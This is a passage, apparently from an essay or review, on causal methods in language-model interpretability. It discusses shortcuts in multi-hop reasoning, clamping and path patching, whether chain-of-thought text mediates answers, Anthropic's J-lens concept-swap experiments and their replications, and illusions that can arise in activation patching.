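Later work gives more reasons to suspect shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, concludes that models often skip the intermediate step by associating the subject directly with the answer. It reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when these shortcuts are removed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first hop. This suggests that the bridge entity is not the only route to the answer.

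One way to prevent shortcuts is to teach a model two invented facts separately, so that its training data contains no direct association between the start of the chain and the end. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was natural. The successes are strong evidence of two-step computation, since neither memorisation nor a shortcut could explain them. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model might store a recently learned fact differently from one that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

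More capable models do better even on natural facts that are unlikely to appear together. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

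These results show that models can combine facts internally, but they may still use a shortcut when one is available. The spider prompt is a worse test than the Tesla question because the link between webs, legs and eight is so familiar.

Liu and colleagues looked for direct recall in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They copied internal states into a separate prompt and recorded which entities the model then named. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token after about 4 layers on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position after 5 to 6. If the model had worked strictly one hop at a time, the bridge entity should have become readable first. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so this result isn't evidence against the simple chain for the spider prompt.

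The order in which entities become readable doesn't show which of them the model uses, so Liu and colleagues also intervened. They replaced activations in normal runs with activations from runs where they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the subject. Disturbing the last few tokens had a much smaller effect in Llama 3, the stronger model. They hypothesize that weaker models rely more on an "intuition-like" recall of the answer.

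### Testing for a bypass

The most direct test is to clamp Z and change the input. For the spider explanation, researchers would run the honey prompt while holding the "animal" variable at its spider value. If this variable fully mediates the answer, the model should give "8" the same score as on the spider prompt. Any difference in score is a natural direct effect. Anthropic's researchers have also applied clamping to Claude models.

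This is the same run as patching the normal value into the altered prompt, but the output is compared with a different answer. Patching studies usually report how far the output has moved from the honey answer, whereas the direct effect is how far it still is from the spider answer. In the toy network, suppose X = 1 is the normal input and X = 0 is the altered one. Setting Z to 1 in the altered run moves Y from 0 to 3, which looks like a success by the first measure. Y is still 1 short of its normal value of 4, and this difference is the effect of X that bypasses Z.

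Clamping can miss a bypass that carries the same value on both prompts, or two bypasses that cancel out. Suppose Y = 3Z + U − V, where U and V are both copies of X. Clamping Z gives a direct effect of zero, even though the routes through U and V are both active. Z meets the definition of complete mediation on these inputs. But if U responds to "webs" and V responds to "spins", a prompt that mentions webs without spinning could give U and V different values, and the explanation would fail on a wider set of prompts.

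Another approach is to remove everything except Z and see whether the behaviour survives. If Z is the reading along a direction $v$ of length 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation over a dataset, researchers can replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = \mu + (v \cdot h - v \cdot \mu)\,v$$

This keeps the concept's current measured value and replaces everything at right angles to it with the average. Researchers have to do this at every position in the layer, because attention could otherwise copy "webs" from another position. In the toy network, the equivalent is to fix U at its average of 0.5. Y then goes from 0.5 to 3.5 as X goes from 0 to 1, a change of 3 instead of 4.

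Researchers can see the missing unit only if they measure the size of the change, because a variable can completely mediate which answer the network gives without completely mediating the score. The test can also miss a route that duplicates Z, as in the network with Y = max(Z, U).

This test can also err in the other direction. Averages may erase the fact that the question is about legs, and the model will then fail even if all its information about the animal passes through Z. Taking the replacement values from the honey prompt avoids this, because that prompt is also about legs. The test is then the same as the clamping test.

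Both tests can show that a bypass exists without showing where it is. For that, researchers can patch single paths, a technique they call path patching. It rests on Pearl's idea of a path-specific effect, in which a variable passes its new value to some of the variables that depend on it while the others continue to receive the old one. Suppose a network computes

$$Z = X, \qquad W = Z + 2X, \qquad Y = W + Z$$

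When X goes from 0 to 1, Y goes from 0 to 4. Both Z and W have to change along the path X → Z → W → Y, so we can't measure that path's share of the effect by clamping either one. We let Z change to 1 but keep the old value of X in the formula for W, which gives W = 1. We then keep the old value of Z in the formula for Y, which gives Y = 1. This path therefore carries 1 of the 4 units. The same procedure gives 2 units for X → W → Y and 1 for X → Z → Y.

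In a language model, researchers could give one attention head the activation from the honey run at the position of "webs" while every other component reads the original. If the score for "8" falls, that head carried relevant information from that position. Pearl notes that some path-specific effects can't be determined from data even with no hidden common causes, but interpretability researchers can compute them because they have the network's formulas.

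Choosing which paths to test is difficult. A single position has a trillion paths, too many to test them all, so negative results on individual paths provide little evidence about the rest. The effect of one path can also depend on the information the others carry.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model could compute its answer in a different way from the one this text describes, although people tend to treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The proposed mediator here is the text, or more precisely the model's internal states at the positions of the reasoning tokens.

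Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested this with patching. They ran each question with and without reasoning in the prompt. In the run with reasoning, they replaced one layer's states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

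Their index is the difference between the two falls divided by their sum. For example, if patching the reasoning tokens causes a fall of 3 units and patching the control tokens causes a fall of 1, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. An index of 1 means that only patching the reasoning tokens caused a fall. They set the index to zero if the control patch causes the larger fall or if both falls are tiny.

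Across 11 models answering multi-step yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged over layers ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was trained specifically for reasoning, scored 0.082, while the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. On 20 school maths problems, the index for DialoGPT-large varied from 0 to 0.868.

These figures are weak evidence. The StrategyQA results come from 20 questions and fairly small models. The "reasoning" was a set of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, so the experiment tested whether models use text they are given, and the results may not hold for text they write themselves. The patches also matched tokens by position, although the two prompts had different lengths, so a reasoning token could receive the state of an unrelated word. The results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every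 column, including the number of layers, which looks like a copying error.

Unlike the 75 per cent in the toy network, the index is also not a share of the effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues define "bypass" as 1 minus the index. But if patching the reasoning and patching the control tokens both do severe damage, the index is zero and the "bypass" is 1, even though the answer depends heavily on the reasoning.

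A low score from patching reasoning tokens in a single layer doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning. Attention in an early layer may copy the relevant information from the reasoning tokens to other positions. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer then won't change the answer, because the information has already moved. The computation bypasses the reasoning tokens in that layer, but the answer still depends on the reasoning. Averaging over all layers makes the problem worse, since a model that copies all the relevant information early will score zero in most of them. Patching the reasoning tokens in every layer at once would better test whether the model used the text at all.

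## A test case: do readable concepts carry two-step reasoning?

The spider prompt is from a set of experiments that come close to testing causal sufficiency in a working language model. Anthropic's researchers, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words and tested whether its reasoning depends on them. The main behaviour is the model's top answer, the inputs are two-hop questions with a one-word intermediate concept, and the interventions swap that concept for another of the same kind. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

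### The Jacobian lens

To intervene on "spider", the researchers needed a direction for it. They found a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary by measuring how small changes in the middle of the network affect its output.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which gives the change in each output of a function per small change in each input. Here the input is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The output is the final residual stream at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this table over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

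$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Let $W_U$ be the fixed matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row per token, and each row is a direction at layer $\ell$. On average, moving an activation along the "spider" row raises the score for "spider" at that position or a later one. To read an activation, the researchers essentially take its dot product with every row and rank the tokens by the result.

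On a single prompt, the slopes reflect both the model's general tendency to output "spider" when the concept is active and its particular use of the concept in that prompt, such as raising the score for "8". Averaging the slopes over many passages keeps the general tendency and mostly cancels the particular uses.

Averaging can also hide directions that affect the output. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens doesn't detect it, even though it changes the score every time. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions in which a small disturbance grows strongly and consistently through the later layers. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model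 isn't using it.

On the spider prompt, "spider" appears among the top tokens in the middle layers. In the first third of the model the readings are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the next token of the output. The researchers therefore limit their claims to a middle band, about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.

### The J-space and the coordinate swap

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any activation. To get a meaningful subset, the researchers define the J-space as all the points that can be reached by adding at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where $k$ is usually 25 or less.

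An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, which they find with an approximate search. The remainder is what is left after subtracting it. Beyond what random directions would explain, the J-space component accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's middle-layer activations, so most of what the model represents there is in the remainder.

To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute the pair of weights $c = V^{+}h$ that best fits the activation $h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swap the two weights:

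$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, with $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (5.6, 0.8, 3)$. The first two entries of $h$ match those of $5v_{\text{spider}} + 1v_{\text{ant}}$, so $c = (5, 1)$. After the swap they match those of $1v_{\text{spider}} + 5v_{\text{ant}}$, which gives $h' = (4, 4, 3)$. The third entry doesn't change because both vectors are zero there.

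Unlike patching, this swap doesn't take the new value from a second prompt. It gives "ant" the strength that "spider" had, which may differ from the strength "ant" would have on a real prompt about ants. The rest of the activation still fits a spider, including any traces of "webs". If the swap succeeds, the new concept's effect outweighs whatever the rest of the activation still contributes toward the old answer. A swap can fail because the model uses a path that bypasses the concept, or just because the edited activation poorly imitates the model's usual "ant" state.

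### Swapping the intermediate concept

When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. A swap counted as a success if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new concept. The success rate was 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

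Swapping in the "ant" vector might change the answer without the model looking up how many legs ants have. If that vector overlaps with the "6" vector, the swap also pushes the model directly towards "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves, over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swaps worked only because of this overlap, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent.

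This means smuggling is unlikely to explain most of the successes, but the comparison covers only trials where the swap worked. It also can't rule out that the overlap contributed a smaller part alongside a real lookup.

An arithmetic prompt gives more specific evidence that later computation operates on the swapped concept. The model had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate values 21 and 42. Replacing 21 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. The vector for 63 thus raised the probability of a different answer in each place, which it should not have done if it merely favoured one particular answer.

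In the same prompt, swapping the inputs 17 and 4 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The researchers also graphed how influence flows through this calculation, with a node for each active J-lens vector and a node for each remainder. Most of the influence on the output went through the remainders. The researchers describe such graphs as partial accounts of the computation.

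### Splitting a concept into two parts

Successful swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but a model might also represent "spider" in another form that affects the answer just as much. To test this, the researchers built a simple probe direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They collected prompts with different clues to the same concept and different questions about it, averaged the model's activations over those prompts, and subtracted the average over all the concepts.

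They then split each probe into a J-space component, made from up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, they used each part separately to swap one concept for another, and counted how often the model's top answer changed to match the new concept.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
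|---|---|
| The two concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The J-space component was more than twice as effective as the remainder, though it was a much smaller part of the probe. The difference is too large to be sampling error. With 90 prompts, the 95 per cent intervals are about 51 to 71 per cent for the component and 20 to 38 per cent for the remainder.

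The last row matters most for sufficiency. Altering the remainder succeeded 28 per cent of the time, but not all of that effect may have bypassed the J-space. Later layers could detect the new concept in the altered remainder and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To block this route, the researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from the normal run. The success rate fell to 6 per cent, so nearly four-fifths of the remainder's successes depended on the J-space changing too.

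The researchers found the same pattern when they asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. Replacing the J-space component of that item with that of another put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainders instead. When they held the J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the remainders had no effect.

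These are strong results about where a concept's influence comes from, but they fall short of showing complete mediation for two reasons. First, they count changes in the top answer, which can hide a bypass. The earlier network, whose preference for "8" over "6" is $S = 3Z + U$, shows how this can happen if $Z$ is the J-space component and $U$ is the remainder. Swapping $U$ from +1 to −1 while clamping $Z$ at +1 lowers $S$ from 4 to 2, so the answer is still "8". The success rate is zero, although $U$ carries a quarter of the total effect. The remainder's influence is visible only when it outweighs the clamped coordinates, which still support the original answer.

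The other reason is that the remainder in this experiment is only the remainder of the probe. The probe averages over prompts with different clues, which removes most of what is specific to any one clue. A shortcut from "webs" and "legs" to "eight" would therefore be in neither part of the "spider" probe, and swapping either part would not affect it. To look for the shortcut, researchers would have to measure the direct effect by changing the prompt while clamping the animal's J-space coordinates.

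The successful swaps limit how strong such shortcuts could be, because the new answer had to outweigh any remaining support for the old one. They don't show that this support was zero.

### Why many swaps fail

About a third of the swaps on two-hop prompts failed even in the larger models. The success rate was lower in a broader experiment, which tested whether a single vector would work in different kinds of question. For example, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

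The failures were concentrated in certain categories. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on numbers. Swaps also failed more often when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave its original answer and ranked the new one lower.

The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, in which case the failures are evidence of a bypass. Or the J-lens vector for "four" may not match the direction the model uses for four very well, in which case the swap never properly changed the concept. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

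There is direct evidence that some swaps fail because the vector matches the concept poorly. The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it has none for a word such as "photosynthesis", which spans several. The researchers built alternative vectors by averaging activations from passages written to end just before a given word. When they used these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. Across 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps became much less successful as the concept's name grew longer, while swaps with the alternative vectors did not. A failed J-lens swap on a long name is therefore poor evidence that the model bypassed the concept.

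### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Sufficiency depends on the behaviour. In the study, the same information sometimes passes through the J-space for one task but not for another. In one experiment, the model read a short passage whose language was obvious but never named. The researchers swapped the passage's language, for example Spanish for French, and gave the model several tasks.

The model answered "French" when asked to name the language. Its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. Results were similar across eight passages.

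The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all of these tasks, so a researcher who only read the model's activations could not have told which answers depended on it. One weakness of the design is that the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still use attention to get the language from the passage itself. The J-space at those earlier positions might therefore have helped the model continue in Spanish.

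A second experiment avoids this problem by intervening at every position. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal width, so the model had to break each line at the right column to continue the text well. This requires keeping some kind of character count, yet the J-lens showed almost no number tokens. Replacing every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

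When the researchers instead asked the model for the length of a line, number tokens appeared in the lens, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S", which is correct for a number in the sixties. The pattern held across 11 passages. J-space counts would therefore explain the model's answers to questions about line length well, but would explain its line breaking poorly.

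A model can even need a concept to avoid a word but not to say it. The researchers used 63 descriptions that each implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. After they removed that concept's J-lens vector from the earlier part of the middle band, the model could still name the concept about as well as before. But when they asked for something of the same type that the description did not imply, such as another country, the model wrongly gave the implied concept about five times as often as before.

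### Removing most of the J-space

The researchers also ablated the J-space broadly. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid simply deleting its next word. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to almost zero. It had little effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar or finding an answer in a given text. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and answering trivia questions fell sharply, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the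 text then contained the intermediate results.

This is evidence that two-hop answers need the J-space, but not that the J-space is enough to account for them.

The researchers interpret the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning, which uses the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. The results also fit a simpler division. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the model chooses from given options or copies from the prompt, while the tasks where it dropped require the model to produce words of its own. The ablation spares the likely next tokens but not words the model would produce a few tokens later, so it may partly be removing upcoming output.

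The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic". The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and the informative question would be which tasks bypass it.

### Reviews and replications

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate variables in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it.

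In one experiment that Nanda found especially convincing, the model chose between A and B. According to the prompt, it had previously chosen A, and the result had made it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these changed the model's choice in both directions. A memorised association seems unlikely to explain this, because whether "repeat" leads to A or B depends on the history in the prompt.

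Nanda was more cautious about factual questions and proposed an alternative to two-step recall. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Its vector for "Paris" may be roughly its vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. The model could then derive each of these parts separately from the question and add them. "France" would be readable in the middle layers, and swapping it for another country would change the answer, but the model would never have looked up the capital of France.

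This alternative predicts that swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective in the same layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate worked better in the earlier layers, which counts against it. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia got different results with a J-lens they built for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. On some two-hop prompts the two swaps were about equally effective, and over the whole dataset swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. Whatever the reason, the successful swaps on those Qwen prompts aren't good evidence for a separate intermediate step.

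The Qwen replication succeeded on multilingual prompts and prompts with typos. It failed on rhyming and arithmetic, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. Nanda also expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating a slightly wrong direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error.

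A separate replication on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and medium, was entirely negative. It compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which applies $W_U$ to middle-layer activations without a Jacobian. The J-lens was worse at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Fitting the lens to more text didn't help.

This is weak evidence about two-step reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had already found that the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token. They regard this as a strength, because a lens that jumps ahead to the output will miss the intermediate steps. In their tests, the J-lens was the best of the three at recovering known intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 test also found that the J-lens was worse at predicting tokens further ahead. That result is harder to dismiss, because the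 lens averages over later positions. But the test didn't examine intermediate concepts or swaps, so it is mainly a reason to doubt that the lens works equally well in every model.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. They showed it a Canadian flag and swapped the single vector for "Canada" with the one for "Australia". The model then answered "Australia" when asked which country the flag represented, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for that country's capital.

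The model's answer for the capital changed to "Canberra" when they used 25 directions for each country and copied in the values from a run on the Australian flag. Over a larger set of flags, even five directions per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals. They chose these directions to reconstruct what was distinctive about the model's state for each flag. About eight directions for different forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half of the answers.

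This model seems to represent the country with more than the vector for its name. Swapping that vector alone is enough to change the direct answer, but not the answer that depends on a further step. The failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model answered without using the country.

The larger sets may carry more than the identity of the country. For Canada, the 25 directions included "maple" and some fragments with no obvious meaning. Huang and Wang excluded tokens for the capitals when choosing directions. But the copied values came from a run on the same question about Australia, and the intervention covered every layer of the language decoder, including late ones where the model would already have computed "Canberra". Some of that answer could have been copied along with the country, because directions for other words can overlap with the direction for the capital. Copying values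 only in layers before the capital becomes readable, as in the depth control used on Claude, would help to separate the effect of the country from that of the answer.

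## Hidden common causes and interventions that move too much

In the flag experiment, the values copied from the Australian run may have encoded "Canberra" as well as "Australia". Any intervention on a concept may similarly change more than that concept. Researchers intervene to rule out hidden common causes, which are unmeasured variables that influence both the concept and the answer. Such variables may exist in a neural network even though researchers can record every activation.

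### Unmeasured causes in a fully recorded network

A common cause can stay hidden even when a researcher has saved every number in layer 20. They can calculate the strength of "spider" from those numbers after choosing a direction for it, but they have no variable for "the text mentions webs" unless they have looked for that too. The recording still contains this unnamed feature, which can influence both "spider" and the model's score for "8".

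Earlier layers can also contain missing causes. Spirtes describes a system whose record begins at time 0. If two variables at time 0 are correlated because something at time −1 caused both, the recorded set omits a common cause. An explanation that begins at layer 20 can omit common causes in the same way, since everything in layer 20 comes from earlier layers.

The situation changes if the explanation includes the whole input. Let W be an unnamed internal variable that affects both Z and Y:

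$$Z = f(X, W), \qquad Y = k(Z, W)$$

The network is deterministic, so the input also determines W. Writing $W = w(X)$ and substituting gives

$$Z = f(X, w(X)), \qquad Y = k(Z, w(X))$$

With W removed, the graph has one arrow from X to Z and another from X to Y. The second arrow is a bypass path from the input that carries W's separate influence on the answer. W is still an omitted common cause under the classical definition, but it can't mislead a researcher who keeps track of X, because two runs on the same input have the same W unless someone intervenes.

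In practice, researchers often describe prompts only by a label, such as the animal. Suppose all the prompts are about spiders, but only half mention webs. Let R be 1 if a prompt mentions webs and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

$$Z = 2 + R, \qquad Y = Z + 2R$$

Prompts that mention webs have Z = 3 and Y = 5, while the others have Z = 2 and Y = 2. A researcher who recorded only "spider" would see Y rise by 3 when Z rises by 1. Z contributes 1 of those 3 units, and the mention of webs contributes the other 2 directly. Because the label leaves out R, R is now a hidden common cause of Z and Y.

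### What an intervention must leave alone

The standard remedy is to intervene by setting Z by hand. This cuts the arrows into Z, so R can no longer affect it, and any resulting change in Y must be due to Z. On a prompt without webs, raising Z from 2 to 3 raises Y from 2 to 3, which is the correct effect. Randomised trials use the same reasoning. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the patients' health can't influence the decision.

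This argument assumes that the intervention changes only Z and whatever Z affects. But researchers intervene on a network by overwriting part of a vector, and that part may also encode other things. According to Spirtes, an action manipulates a variable only if it sets that variable and leaves the others in the system alone, so whether an action qualifies depends on which variables the system includes. In the graph prompt → spider → 8, an edit along the "spider" direction seems to manipulate only "spider" because the graph has no other internal variable. If we add a variable for "web", we may find that the same edit changes both.

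Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol. In their example, this is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. An instruction to raise total cholesterol by 10 points can be followed by raising either one, so two perfectly randomised trials could find opposite effects. The results would differ because the trials tested different interventions, not because of confounding.

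Setting the strength of a concept involves a similar choice. Many activations have the same value along a "spider" direction, and the usual intervention uses the one closest to the original. This is convenient, but changing the animal in the prompt may change the model's activations quite differently.

### Two features that always occur together

An intervention that moves too much can lead a researcher to credit the wrong concept. Suppose an activation has two entries, A for "spider" and B for "webs", and the network's output is just B. In every prompt the researcher has, A and B are both 0 or both 1.

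To find a direction for A, the researcher subtracts the average activation without A, (0, 0), from the average with it, (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, this gives $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along $v$ from a prompt with A into one without it gives

$$h' = (0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$$

The patch changed B as well as A, so the output's change from 0 to 1 does not show that A mediates it completely. Changing the first entry alone gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

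To separate features A and B, the researcher needs prompts that contain one without the other. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would not help, since any measurement that detects A in them also detects B.

### Patching a dormant pathway

In this example, the output depended on a feature that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can also work through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces three internal values, and the output $y$ equals the input:

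$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first value is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0, but the output would change if it weren't. On ordinary inputs, only the third value carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose we now patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values and leaves out the third. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the disconnected value to switch on the dormant one, even though the result makes this direction seem to be where the network stores its input.

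Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as the giver of a bottle of milk, and stops just before the recipient's name. The model completes it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that it does so partly by tracking whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for this information in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100 per cent reduction means the average preference fell to zero.

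| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP reduced the preference by almost half, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this learned direction was an illusion. After checking the residual-stream direction with further experiments, they considered it faithful to the model's computation.

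Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion", arguing that such effects are "simply facts about how networks work". They also showed that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the toy network, the third value carries the input, but part of its direction is disconnected when we consider the second and third values together, because changes to them can cancel in the output. Removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

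Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this kind of objection by arguing that several components often contribute to the same answer, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

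The dispute is partly about whether a network's division into components has any special status. Makelov and colleagues concede that it has none in the toy network, because a different choice of coordinates would make the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues' example shows that the fall from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent doesn't prove there is an illusion. The whole-MLP result is stronger evidence, because that patch transfers everything the MLP computes on the other sentence and still doesn't move the model towards the other name. Two parts of the MLP might carry the information and cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation. Either way, the MLP's net effect does not explain the model's answer.

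### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) systematically compares the effects of directions found by distributed alignment search with the effects of the whole activations they belong to. Copying a whole activation from another run involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself does with that activation. The directions often have a larger effect than the whole activation.

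The two-feature example shows how patching one direction can raise the output more than patching the whole activation. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1, and so does patching B alone. Patching along $v = (0.383, 0.924)$, which lies halfway between the B axis and the shared direction, changes the activation to (0.5, 1.207) and raises the output by 1.207. Patching only the part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ would lower the output by 0.207.

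Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect doesn't make that part a purer version of the concept. Here, a search for the direction with the largest effect would choose a mixture of B and A rather than B itself, the only feature the network uses.

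In six small language models, learned directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, encourages this because it keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, even beyond the probability the other prompt would produce. At sites just before the output, directions trained with this loss typically moved the output 1.6 to 3 times as far as changing the whole prompt did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the prompt, they typically came within 3 per cent of that effect.

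They also tested whether a second feature could explain the excess. In some sentence pairs, the subject changed from one noun to another as well as from plural to singular, as in "senators" and "minister". If the change of noun pushed the output in the opposite direction, the whole activation's effect would look too small. But the excess was about as large in pairs that changed only the number, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the explanation for those tasks, although some other feature might always accompany the plural.

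In a test of complete mediation on the network with Y = 3Z + U, patching Z should move Y by 3 of the 4 units. A researcher who trains a direction until Y moves by 4 will overstate the effect of Z and hide the bypass through U. Something similar happened in the real models when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at internal sites to match the effect of changing the whole prompt. The directions again tended to have larger effects than the whole activation at the site. The same kind of excess may explain why Sutter and colleagues found linear maps that scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

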